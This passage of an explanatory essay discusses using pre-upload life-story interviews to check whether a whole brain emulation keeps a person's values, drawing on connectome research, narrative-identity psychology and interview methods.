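# Life-story interviews as records of a person's values before mind uploading

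## Why would anyone record a person's values before uploading?

A whole brain emulation is software that would reproduce the working of one particular scanned brain, or the mind that would run on that software. Uploading is the process of making one. If a person were uploaded, others would need a way to tell whether it had worked, including whether the emulation still cared about what the person cared about. One proposal is to make a pre-upload record, which consists of interviews, recordings and transcripts in which the person tells their life story before the scan. Others could later ask the emulation for its own account of the same life, called a retelling, and compare the two. Psychologists have long collected life stories from living people, but nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim about how such a comparison would turn out is an inference from research on living people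 and on language models.

### Scan, model, run

In 2008, the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the standard roadmap for mind uploading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes it as three steps: scan the brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer.

With present methods, scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. AI software aligns the images and traces each nerve cell across sections, and people then correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which cells connect to which. It contains little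 information about how strong each connection is or which molecules are present there, so researchers also want recordings of brain activity, which require a living subject.

In the modelling step, a set of equations represents each neuron. In a common simple version, the neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it over time, and fires and resets when the total passes a threshold. More detailed versions model individual ion channels. Modellers adjust the free parameters in these equations until the model reproduces recorded activity. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the parameters from structure, which leaves many undetermined. They then run the model by computing its activity forward in time, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and turn the output into movement or speech.

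Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

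By late 2026, brain mapping had progressed as far as insects. Researchers published a complete connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest human volume mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. People had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the report, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and gives a budget threshold of $100 billion for a human connectome. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, finds it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain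 running on a computer, within decades rather than in the next few years. This is one well-informed enthusiast's guess, though he recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he found the idea absurd in 2023.

Some projects with similar names have a different goal. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model might predict brain activity well, but such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the model would not contain any one person's wiring and could not be examined for that person's values.

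### The checking problem

Proofreading the female fly's brain took about 19 minutes of human work per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that pace, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take some 27 billion hours, or more than 13 million working years, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's. So if anyone ever reconstructs a human brain, machines will do nearly all of the tracing and probably much of the modelling, including choosing the numbers that the scan doesn't determine. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that draws heavily on the same report, leaves open whether emulation could arrive before superintelligence. If it arrives afterwards, people may receive an emulation that an AI system built by methods they cannot follow.

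People could check an upload by looking inside it, or judge it by what it says and does. A dispute over a virtual fly shows how weak the second test can be. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of the fly walking, grooming and feeding. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, traces the figure to an earlier model of the fly brain. That model's makers had checked 164 predictions against experiments on feeding and antennal grooming, and 91% of them held. This is a good result for two circuits, but it does not measure the whole animal's behaviour. By mid-October Eon had published no peer-reviewed account of the virtual fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’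 raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) describe a deliberately absurd simulation. They connected the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly body. Random connections carried readings from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons. The team then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, using the filmed movements of real flies as the target. The simulated body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot have encoded how to walk. The researchers note that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in its place, because all the learning took place in the artificial network that converted its output into leg commands.

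This does not prove that the brain model contributes as little to the behavior of Eon's fly, and walking is much simpler than telling a life story. But a human emulation would also need a converter from neural activity to speech. If its builders trained the converter on recordings of the person, the emulation might talk exactly like them regardless of what the brain model was doing.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* concludes from the Eon case that testers have to open the model and check whether its internal activity matches that of the living brain. The foundation itself promotes brain emulation, and its demand seems right, but for a human being there is very little recorded activity to match. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of single neurons in people come only from clinical settings and cover extremely small volumes, and that nobody has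 yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. They add that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation, and they expressly leave the preservation of personality out of their report. For the foreseeable future, then, testers would have to rely on outward behavior more than anyone should like.

An outward test needs something to compare with. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that even genetically identical flies have small individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that persists for days. To learn whether an emulated fly had kept its bias, someone would have had to film the living fly before fixing its brain in resin. Likewise, if the scan destroys a person's brain, nobody can ask the original afterwards what mattered to them. Friends and relatives could testify, and letters might survive, but the person's own considered account exists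 only if someone recorded it before the scan.

### Same person, same memories, same values

Suppose someone uploads Halina, a 62-year-old ferry engineer who has crewed her town's volunteer lifeboat since she was 25. Her family wants to know whether the upload worked, and they may mean several things by that.

The family may be asking whether the emulation is Halina, which is a question about personal identity that no interview can settle. If the operators ran two copies from a single scan, both could give the same retelling word for word, and the family still wouldn't know whether either was the woman they knew.

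They may be asking whether it has her memories, which is closer to an ordinary factual question. The family can ask the emulation about the winter the engine room flooded and who was on shift, then check its answers against logbooks, photographs and what other people remember. The Carboncopies Foundation raises this question, among others, when it asks whether an upload carries the specific memories of an individual. It calls a model without those memories generic.

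Or they may be asking whether it has her values: what it would protect, what it would refuse to do, and what it would give up and for whom. An emulation could remember every lifeboat call but no longer see why anyone should go out on one, or it could have forgotten most of the calls and still be unable to ignore an alarm. Both are easy to imagine because memories and values can change separately in living people. Someone who loses their faith, for example, usually still remembers praying.

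The proposal to record life stories before uploading is about values, but retelling those stories tests memory most directly, so the two are easy to confuse. Getting the dates and names right doesn't show that the emulation is Halina or that it wants what she wanted, though her family will be tempted to conclude both. The emulation's report that it feels like the same person is little further evidence, because a simulation could say that too.

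### Where values sit in a personality

In a 2019 interview with Nautilus, *How Aging Shapes Narrative Identity*, the Northwestern University psychologist Dan McAdams divides personality into three layers. People begin as social actors, with traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness that show in how they behave around others. During childhood they also become motivated agents, with goals, values and plans. From the teenage years on they also become autobiographical authors, who put together a story of how they became who they are.

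At the level of traits, Halina is quiet, punctual and slow to anger. On a questionnaire, she would score high on conscientiousness and low on extraversion. This description is accurate, but it would also fit thousands of other people.

Her goals and values narrow the possibilities. She wants the lifeboat station to stay open after she retires. She once turned down a better-paid post in another port because it would have left the crew short-handed. Her tie to the crew is a commitment, meaning a lasting tie to a person, group, cause or principle that someone treats as binding even when it requires sacrifice.

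At 23, Halina swapped a night shift to go to a wedding, and the man who took her place drowned. For two years she could not work near water. She joined the lifeboat the week she came back, and she says that this was when she became someone who turns up. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) describes a narrative identity as an internalised and evolving life story that joins the reconstructed past to an imagined future. McAdams and McLean would call Halina's story a redemption sequence, in which a plainly bad event leads to a good outcome. She is also doing what psychologists call autobiographical reasoning, explaining who she is through what happened to her.

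McAdams puts values in the middle layer, with goals, rather than in the life story. The story is still worth recording because it can show what Halina's loyalty is based on and whom it covers, which she could not show by ticking "loyalty" on a list.

All the layers change over time. McAdams told Nautilus that people tend to become more conscientious and agreeable with age, that in their forties or fifties their goals shift from gaining things to keeping what they have, and that after about 50 their life stories become more positive and sometimes simpler. "The past is always up for grabs," he said, although what actually happened and what other people will believe set limits. If Halina's emulation tells a more positive version of her life ten years after the scan, that may be a sign of damage, or it may be roughly what Halina would have done by then anyway.

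### Three measures

To separate damage from ordinary change, researchers need numbers from living people, and three kinds of number come up throughout this field.

**Interrater agreement** is how far independent coders give the same text the same code. Suppose two coders read 100 scenes from life stories, each marks 50 of them as redemptive, and they give the same verdict on 80. Coders who marked 50 scenes each at random would still agree on about 50, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

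kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the theme is rare, and each coder marks only 10 of the 100 scenes with 5 in common, they agree on 90 scenes overall. Chance alone would give 82, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The coders agree more often than before, but their agreement is weaker after correcting for chance. This matters for values because a commitment that governs a whole life may appear in only two or three scenes.

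**Event overlap** is the share of events in one telling that appear again in a later one. If Halina's record contains 20 events and the emulation's retelling includes 12 of them, the overlap is 12 / 20, or 60%. If the retelling has 16 events in total, dividing by 16 instead would give 75%, so a reader has to know which telling supplies the denominator. Neither figure means much until the reader also knows how much overlap living people show when they tell their life stories twice.

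**Rank-order stability** is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is high when people keep their places relative to one another. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for some theme, and five years later they score 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, although everyone's score has risen by two points. If they had instead scored 2, 1, 4 and 3 the second time, the group's average would not have changed, but the correlation would be 0.6.

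A single emulation has no rank order. Halina's family would have one record and one retelling, and they couldn't tell directly from a group-level correlation whether a two-point gap between the two is large. They would need to know how much individual people's scores usually change over the same length of time, which a study may not report even if it reports a high correlation.

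## Why might a life story hold values that a questionnaire misses?

In the value survey that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, respondents rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. One of the values is "loyal", which the survey defines as faithful to one's friends and group. Researchers usually average its rating with those for values such as "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving" to get a score for benevolence, one of ten broad values in Schwartz's theory.

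Suppose Halina, the ferry engineer, and Owen, who keeps the accounts at her harbour, both rate loyalty 6 on a questionnaire. Halina is loyal to whoever crews the lifeboat, including two people she can't stand, while Owen is loyal to his younger brother, whom he raised after their parents died. When the brother stole from the lifeboat fund, Owen sold his house to repay the money and told nobody.

| | Value survey | Halina's life story | Owen's life story |
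|---|---|---|---|
| How important is loyalty? | 6 for both | No number, though she returns to it often | No number, and he never uses the word |
| Loyalty to whom? | No entry | Anyone on the crew | His brother |
| Why? | No entry | A man drowned on a shift he took for her | He brought the boy up |
| What did it cost? | No entry | A better-paid post | His house, and some honesty |

If an emulation of Halina also rated loyalty 6, her family could not tell whether it had kept her loyalty or had ended up with something closer to Owen's.

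The survey does have advantages. Everyone rates the same entries, so researchers can compare thousands of people, and the list includes values that a person's life has never tested. If nobody ever offered Halina a bribe, she might tell her whole life story without mentioning honesty.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, another common instrument, has a similar design. Van den Berg and Corrias (2023) explain in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* that respondents judge how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, and how far they agree with general statements, such as that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Researchers add up six answers for each of five moral concerns, including loyalty. Halina and Owen could get the same total on this questionnaire too. Van den Berg and Corrias report that studies linking such general scores to specific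 moral behaviour find weak associations at best, and they suspect that the lack of context is the cause.

### The argument from particular commitments

Four philosophers supply the premises of an argument that this lack of context is more than a practical nuisance.

1. Nobody can tell what a person is doing without knowing some history. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a man digging in his garden. He may be taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and an observer has to know something about the garden and the marriage to say which. MacIntyre adds that people start life with debts and roles they did not choose, as somebody's child or as a citizen of some city, so that what they owe depends on which stories they belong to. Halina's refusal of the better post looks like a lack of ambition to anyone who has not heard about the drowning.

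2. People judge their own lives by what they hold to be worthwhile, and for this they need a past and a future. Charles Taylor argues in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that people do more than want things. They also rank some wants as worthier than others, and their commitments give them the standpoint from which to do so. Since hardly anyone has fully become what they think they should be, they care whether they are getting closer, which they can judge only by looking at where they have come from.

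3. Some values consist partly in holding to them after the inclination has gone. Paul Ricoeur distinguishes two ways in which a person lasts through time. One is character, the settled habits and dispositions by which others recognize someone. The other is self-constancy, which he illustrates with keeping one's word: even if my desires change, "I will hold firm". Van den Berg and Corrias give the example of wedding vows, in which two people promise to care for each other through changes of circumstance and of character. If Halina has come to hate going out at night and still goes, a description of her current inclinations leaves out the most important thing about her loyalty. For Ricoeur, people connect these two sides of themselves by telling a story in which the habits and the promises belong to the same person.

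4. A trait or value belongs to a person by fitting into the story that she lives by. Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), separates the question of whether someone is the same person as before from the question of which actions, experiences and values are truly hers. Her answer to the latter is that they are hers if they have a place in her self-narrative. Most of this narrative stays implicit, but the person must be able to explain parts of it when someone asks, and it must fit the basic facts. A man who sincerely describes surviving a shipwreck that never happened does not thereby become a survivor.

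Two people who agree on every general value may still differ in their commitments, their reasons, and what they would regard as betrayal. Anyone who describes their values without their life histories will miss these differences.

The premises seem right for commitments like Halina's, but they mostly show that the history matters, and a life story is only one person's account of that history. Station logs, letters and the crew's testimony also record some of it, and a pre-upload record that included them would satisfy MacIntyre just as well as a long interview. The argument also partly rests on the value of specific detail, which questionnaires can ask for too. A researcher who knew Halina could write an item asking whether she would put to sea for a crew member she disliked.

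Van den Berg and Corrias describe a man who values fairness above everything and is queueing in a theme park when two boys of about ten push in front of him. He is annoyed, then remembers being cheeky with his own brother at that age. The park is quiet and only adults are waiting behind him, so he lets the boys stay and considers this fair. His answer to a questionnaire item about queue-jumping would have predicted the opposite. They argue that people reinterpret their values in each new situation in the light of episodes from their own lives, and that a list of more detailed rules would not capture this.

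This is persuasive about the queue, but it is also a problem for recorded life stories. If the man had given a life-story interview a year earlier, he might never have mentioned playing with his brother, because nothing had yet made it relevant. An interview also fixes an interpretation at one moment. Van den Berg and Corrias accept that people draw on their self-narratives when they fill in questionnaires. They argue that the loss happens afterwards, when researchers reduce the answers to a set of stable traits. Reducing an interview to a few scores would cause much the same loss.

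### People who do not live their lives as stories

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejects two claims that he thinks other philosophers accept too easily. The first is that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as some sort of story, and the second is that they ought to, because a good life requires it. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the past and will exist in the future. Episodic people, among whom he counts himself, have little or no such sense. He knows that he is a human being with a past and remembers parts of it, but he does not feel that the self he now experiences was present then, and he has no interest in making his life into a narrative.

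Strawson also denies that Episodic people make worse friends. He argues that friendship shows in how someone treats a friend now and doesn't depend on shared memories. His example is Montaigne, who complained about his terrible memory and thought himself better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson worries more about people who constantly tell their own story. He argues that people tend to alter the past each time they retell it, so these narrators may end up understanding themselves less accurately.

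Schechtman replied that the self-narrative she has in mind is mostly implicit and need not resemble a novel. It requires only that a person's past and future affect how she understands the present, as when she pays a bill because she remembers ordering the goods. Strawson had anticipated a reply like this. He thinks that if even making coffee counts as narrative, because it involves doing things in the right order, then the claim is true but trivial. Schechtman has tried to define a position that requires more than the planning needed to make coffee but less than seeing one's life as a work of literature. Whether this position is stable is still open to argument.

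It seems that a person can have strong commitments and still tell a thin life story. An admirer of Ricoeur might object that nobody can keep a promise without regarding the person who made it as himself. Strawson can reasonably reply that to be bound by a promise he needs to know that he made it, and he can know this without feeling that he was there.

An Episodic person may give a short pre-upload interview with few turning points and little explanation of how one thing led to another. Coders would find few themes in it, and a reader might conclude that the person cared about little. The interviewer would do better to stop pressing for a plot and ask whom the person would help tomorrow, what they would refuse to do, and what they have turned down lately. The record would also have to rely more on relatives' accounts and ordinary documents. If an emulation of such a person fluently told a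 rich, well-shaped story of overcoming adversity, the family would have reason to worry, because the person they knew never talked like that.

### What stories add to trait scores

A measure has incremental validity if it improves predictions made with other measures. If trait questionnaires account for 30% of the differences in well-being within some group, and adding coded life stories raises this to 35%, the stories have contributed five percentage points. Stories that only repeated the trait scores in other words would contribute roughly nothing.

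Jonathan Adler and colleagues reviewed the research on this in *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2015). They sorted what coders look for in stories into four groups:

- motivational themes, chiefly agency (mastery, achievement and status) and communion (love, care and belonging)
- affective themes, such as redemption
- integrative meaning, or what narrators conclude about themselves from events
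- structure, such as how coherent the story is.

They concluded that stories improve predictions of well-being, both at the time of telling and later, but that the evidence is weakest for a story's structure. How well organized an emulation's retelling is should therefore carry little weight.

*Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being* is one of the longer studies. Each year for nine years, 157 adults with an average age of 56 reported their well-being and symptoms of depression and wrote about the greatest challenge in their lives, producing 1,211 accounts in total. Agency and communion in these accounts were associated with well-being and depression over time, even after the researchers controlled for personality traits.

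Two studies described by McAdams and McLean make it less likely that people write more hopeful stories only because they already feel better. In one, final-year school students who found positive meaning in a difficult turning point had higher well-being than those who did not, even allowing for their well-being three years earlier. In the other, psychotherapy patients wrote short accounts of their treatment before each of at least twelve sessions, and agency in these accounts increased before the patients' health improved. McAdams and McLean still say researchers need many more longitudinal studies and experiments to sort out cause and effect.

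None of this evidence concerns values directly. Well-being is easy to measure, but people can be thriving or miserable with any set of commitments. The studies also compared stories mostly with trait inventories. Stories add something to a score for extraversion, but this doesn't establish that they would add anything to Schwartz's survey, on which people rate their values directly.

### When the two formats disagree

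Earlier studies have also measured agency and communion in the same people through both self-reports and stories. *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* (Kemper, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes the correlation between the two measures as absent to low. People who describe themselves as ambitious and assertive are hardly more likely than others to tell stories full of mastery and achievement.

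Kemper and colleagues suggest that life stories express something more implicit than a deliberate judgment about oneself. They analysed 561 short life stories that 172 Germans told over twelve years, starting when the youngest were eight. On questionnaires, men consistently describe themselves as more agentic than women do, but in these stories the sexes did not reliably differ in agency. Women's stories did contain more communion, with about 19 themes per 100 segments of text against 16 for men. Kemper and colleagues speculate that young women may tell their lives as agentically as men do while still consciously seeing themselves as less agentic.

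Questionnaires and life stories do not always diverge. McAdams and McLean report that middle-aged adults who score high on questionnaires about generativity, a commitment to the welfare of future generations, tend to tell more redemption stories like Halina's. That link is between a self-rated concern and a style of storytelling, not between two expressions of the same value.

The psychologist Jeremy Frimer and two colleagues ran three studies in which people either rated the importance of goals on an inventory or described in their own words what it was like to pursue them. In the ratings, people appeared to care about others as much as about themselves, but the descriptions were mainly about self-interest. Participants thought the descriptions were more realistic and the ratings more idealistic. When the researchers asked them to think idealistically, their descriptions became more moral.

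Frimer and his colleagues interpret this as a difference between the self that others watch and the self that acts. Whether or not they are right, whoever compares a person with her emulation would have to use the same format both times. If Halina had only filled in an inventory before the scan and her emulation then described its goals at length, the emulation might seem more selfish than she was, even though only the format had changed.

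In *Life Narratives and the Ten Aspects of the Big Five* (2026), Chou, Dittmer and colleagues provide evidence for a less dramatic explanation of some low correlations. The Big Five are the broad traits that most trait questionnaires measure. Each divides into two narrower traits, such as industriousness and orderliness for conscientiousness. The researchers gave a questionnaire covering all ten narrow traits to two groups of American undergraduates. One group of 219 wrote two pages about their life histories or personal characteristics, and the other group of 107 wrote about a high point, a low point and a turning point.

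When the researchers pooled the groups and controlled for the overlap between the two halves of conscientiousness, industrious students told more agentic stories and orderly students told less agentic ones. These opposite tendencies would partly cancel out on a single conscientiousness scale, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the trait was unrelated to the stories. The same could happen with a broad value such as benevolence. When the writing task was open-ended and the researchers used a larger set of codes, other themes seemed to reflect the students' traits better. The analysis was exploratory, and with 326 students even a pooled correlation near zero is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction, so these pairings of traits and themes could easily change in another sample.

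### New information or noise?

A low correlation between stories and questionnaires is what one would expect if stories contained new information. It is also what one would expect if story scores were mostly random. Random error shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Reliability here means roughly how well a measure correlates with itself when researchers take it twice in quick succession.

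Kemper and colleagues measured the reliability of life-story scores. In the first wave of their research, 105 participants aged between about 8 and 20 told their life stories twice, two weeks apart, to different interviewers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.46 for agency and 0.66 for communion. If a questionnaire had a respectable reliability of 0.80, its observed correlation with the stories would be only √(0.46 × 0.80), or about 0.61, for agency and 0.73 for communion, even if both measured exactly the same thing. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30 for agency and 0.36 for communion.

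Noise is a serious problem, especially for agency, because it could make a moderate relation look weak, but it could not by itself hide a very strong one. If a study found a correlation of 0.10 for agency, correcting for this much error would raise it only to about 0.16. Careless coding explains little of the noise, since Kemper's coders agreed at kappas of 0.72 or better in a later check. Most of the inconsistency came from the tellers, who were children and young people. Adults may be more consistent, in which case noise would weaken the correlations even less.

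The gender result is harder to interpret. Noise obscures differences between groups, and agency is the noisier of the two themes, so the analysis may have missed a small difference between men and women. A larger sample, or several stories from each person, could show whether one exists.

Even if the part of a story score that isn't noise is something questionnaires miss, it could have little to do with values. Kemper and colleagues counted unfulfilled themes separately, such as wanting friends and not having any. If a communion score measured how much someone cares about closeness, people who told many stories of fulfilled communion should also have told many of thwarted communion, because both kinds show that closeness matters to them. The two correlated at only 0.26. The researchers conclude that what people say depends on what has happened to them and on whether they tend to see events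 positively or negatively, and that the two kinds of theme don't seem to reflect a single underlying importance of communion. The standard way of coding counts only fulfilled themes, so a lonely man who longs for company would score low on communion, and an emulation's score might fall simply because its later life had gone badly.

Culture is another source of consistent differences. McAdams and McLean describe research on Israeli and Palestinian youths, who built the plots of their national histories into their own life stories. The Israelis told mostly stories of redemption, while the Palestinians told mostly stories of tragedy and of contamination, in which something good turns bad. This difference doesn't show that one group valued recovery more than the other.

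To test whether life stories reveal people's values, researchers need evidence of those values from outside the stories. One way to get it is to find people who have made sacrifices for their values and compare their stories with other people's.

### Moral exemplars

Lawrence Walker, a Canadian psychologist, has taken this approach for years. His 2016 conference paper *A Few Things Moral Exemplars Have Shown Me about Character* summarizes a study that he and Frimer published in 2007. They recruited winners of two Canadian honours, one for long-term volunteering and one for risking one's life to save others, and matched each winner with an ordinary person of similar background. Everyone completed trait inventories, described their goals and gave a life-story interview.

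Seven of 14 personality variables distinguished the award winners from the others, and all seven came from the life stories. The winners' stories had 66% more redemption and 51% less contamination. The winners also mentioned people who had helped them in early life almost three times as often, though no interviewer had asked about helpers. Both kinds of winner expressed more agency and more communion than the people they were matched with.

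This is the best evidence here that stories contain more than noise, since random scores would not separate people who had won an award years before from people who hadn't. But the volunteers and the rescuers also differed from each other on seven variables, including the trait of nurturance and two kinds of goals. So conventional measures did pick up a difference in values between people who had given years of care and people who had made one brave rescue. Those measures covered traits and goals, and a survey of values might have separated winners from non-winners better.

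The interviews also took place after the awards, and a national honour might change how people tell their life stories. Walker thinks this is unlikely to explain the results. He argues that trait ratings are transparent and easy to adjust, so if winning had changed how people saw themselves, the change should have appeared in those ratings first.

The opposite seems at least as likely, because being honoured at a ceremony gives a person good reason to start seeing an old hardship as a beginning. Interviews recorded before anyone had won an award would be much stronger evidence.

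Life stories can show why people hold their commitments. Losing a child, for example, was more common among the volunteers than among the rescuers or the volunteers' own comparison group. Walker calls this finding serendipitous and thinks these people coped partly by finding some meaning in the death. A trait inventory would not record such a loss, and a value survey would show only a high rating for helpfulness.

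Frimer has focused on how values relate to each other within a story. He and his colleagues wrote a manual for coding Schwartz's categories of values in people's narratives. They count power and achievement as agency, and benevolence and universalism (Schwartz's name for concern for all people and for nature) as communion. In his 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Why be good?*, Frimer argues that these two motives compete in most people, while moral exemplars come to pursue their own interests by promoting those of others.

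He and his colleagues tested the idea on 25 winners of the volunteering award and 25 matched people, using life-review interviews and lists of personal goals. The winners expressed more of both motives and were more likely to combine them. The combination appeared only when the researchers defined the motives by whose interests a person was promoting, so the result depends on a coding choice.

A life story can show which of a person's goals serves another, which separate ratings cannot capture. Imagine two lifeboat volunteers who both rate achievement and helpfulness 6. One wants to become coxswain so that she can train the crew properly, while the other trains the crew because he wants to become coxswain. If the station gave the job to someone else, she would probably go on training people and he might stop. A questionnaire could ask which goal serves the other, but its author would need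 to think of that pair in advance, whereas people telling a story often explain why they wanted something.

Most of the evidence from coded stories concerns general themes. A communion score rises equally for a scene about a brother and a scene about a crew, so Halina and Owen could tie on communion just as they tied on loyalty. The transcripts still contain their particular commitments, but researchers would have to check those in a different way. They could recruit people with matching survey ratings, interview each person twice with different interviewers, and see whether each one named the same people and gave the same reasons both times. Friends who had not read the transcripts could then say whom each person had made sacrifices for. If Owen talked about his brother in both interviews, and the friend who helped him move out of the house also named the brother, the match would probably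 not be due to chance.

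## What does a life-story interview ask, and how should it be held?

Psychologists who collect life stories mostly take their questions from *The Life Story Interview*, by Dan McAdams. An outline of the revised version (McAdams, 2007) lists 23 questions in seven parts, which should take about two hours. Few researchers ask all of them. *Narrative Identity's Nomological Network* (Dunlop, 2021) explains that researchers typically ask only for life chapters or a few key scenes, sometimes in a written questionnaire. Most findings about life stories therefore come from only parts of the interview.

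### The seven parts

The interviewer begins by asking the person to imagine their life as a book, name two to seven chapters, and explain how each one led to the next. This takes 15 to 30 minutes. The chapter breaks show what the person counts as a beginning or an end. Halina might start a chapter in the week she joined the lifeboat crew. She might instead divide her life by the towns she lived in, which would reveal little about her commitments.

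The interviewer next asks about eight key scenes: a high point, a low point, a turning point, a good and a bad memory from childhood, a vivid adult memory, an occasion when the person acted wisely, and a religious, spiritual or mystical experience. For the turning point, the interviewer asks which episode changed the person or their life, who was there, what the person thought and felt, and what it shows about them. The answer may explain how a commitment began, as the drowning does for Halina. A high point may show whose good fortune the person treats as their own, and childhood scenes can bring up loyalties the person never chose.

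If someone doesn't want to describe the lowest point of their life, McAdams lets the interviewer ask about any very bad experience instead. This is humane, but the interviewer should record the substitution. Otherwise, a later reader might mistake that experience for the person's lowest point and wonder why the emulation named a different one.

In the third part, about the future, the interviewer asks what the next chapter will be, what the person hopes to accomplish, and whether they have a life project, which could be anything from a family to a hobby. Halina would probably talk about keeping the lifeboat station open. The interviewer also asks why the project matters, and that answer is more useful for a pre-upload record because an emulation without a body could still care whether the lifeboat had a crew, even though it could not join one.

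The fourth part covers the greatest challenge of the person's life, a health crisis of their own or in their close family, the loss of someone important, and their greatest failure or regret. The question about failure or regret may be the best in the interview for finding commitments, because people usually regret breaking a promise only if they thought it was binding. But people also regret mistakes that broke no commitment, such as bad investments, so the interviewer has to find out what the regret is about.

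In the fifth part, on personal ideology, the interviewer asks about religious and ethical beliefs, political views, how all of these have changed, and which value matters most in human living. The interviewer also invites the person to add anything else. This part is the most like a questionnaire, and Halina and Owen could both answer "loyalty". The question about the most important value also concerns human life in general, so a man who gave up most of his own freedom to raise a child might still answer "freedom". The question about change is more useful here because it can bring up commitments the person used to have and the reasons they ended.

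In the sixth part, the interviewer asks only whether one theme runs through the whole story. The answer shows how the person would summarize their own life, but the question also encourages them to make the story neater than their life was. An Episodic person such as Galen Strawson could honestly answer no. Finally, the interviewer asks what the conversation was like and how it may have affected the person. If the person says they had never connected two events before today, that connection may not be settled.

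None of the 23 questions directly asks whom the person would make sacrifices for, or when they would stop. An interviewer can follow up, but has little time to do so. If the chapters take 20 minutes of the two hours, each of the other 22 questions gets about four and a half minutes. Spreading the interview over several days would make sense for a record that someone may consult decades later.

Even a complete transcript leaves things out. Dunlop recommends adding self-reports, reports from people who know the narrator, and observations of how the narrator behaves while talking. One self-report he lists is a 20-item questionnaire about whether people think of their lives as stories. If an Episodic person filled it in before the scan, a later reader would know not to expect the emulation to tell much of a life story.

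### Twenty minutes without questions

Interviewers in the German MainLife study, which collected the life stories that Kemper and colleagues analysed, ask hardly anything. Participants write their seven most important memories on cards and lay them out in order, which makes sure that specific events get into the story. They then talk for 15 to 20 minutes about how they became the person they are, working in all seven memories. The interviewer encourages them to go on but asks no questions. *The Episodicity of Verbal Reports of Personally Significant Autobiographical Memories* uses a 15-minute version in which the only interruption is a reminder of the time after ten minutes.

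The advantage of this format is that the person decides what to mention. If Halina brings up the lifeboat crew unprompted, that is better evidence that they matter to her than if she names them when asked about loyalty. McAdams's interviewer, by contrast, asks everyone for a turning point, and people who can't think of one have to describe some other important change. A reader therefore can't conclude from a turning point in the interview that the person sees their life as having one. Kemper and colleagues also suspect that people who tell their whole life in one go produce more stable themes than people who pick out separate scenes, because they draw on better-organized memories.

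The disadvantage of a free narrative is that nobody asks about what is missing. Owen might talk for 20 minutes without mentioning that he sold his house, and a reader could not tell whether he had forgotten it, hidden it or thought it unimportant. Some evidence suggests that readers are bad at this. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI interviewers on simulated interviewees, some of which had poor memories. Three people experienced in qualitative research read excerpts from these interviews and from interviews with humans. They could judge traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose, but struggled to judge memory because they could not know what an interviewee had failed to recall. A free narrative also has no section on beliefs or plans, so these appear only if the person thinks of them.

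*The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment* used a format in between. Older adults, some of them with Alzheimer's disease, told their life story without interruption, but had ten minutes for each of four periods of their life. The time limit keeps a talkative person from spending the whole interview on their schooldays.

A pre-upload record can include both a free narrative and answers to McAdams's questions. The interviewer could collect the narrative on the first day and start the questions on the second. The reverse order would be worse, because spending two hours on McAdams's categories would probably shape how Halina tells her life the next day.

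### Why the same person might answer differently

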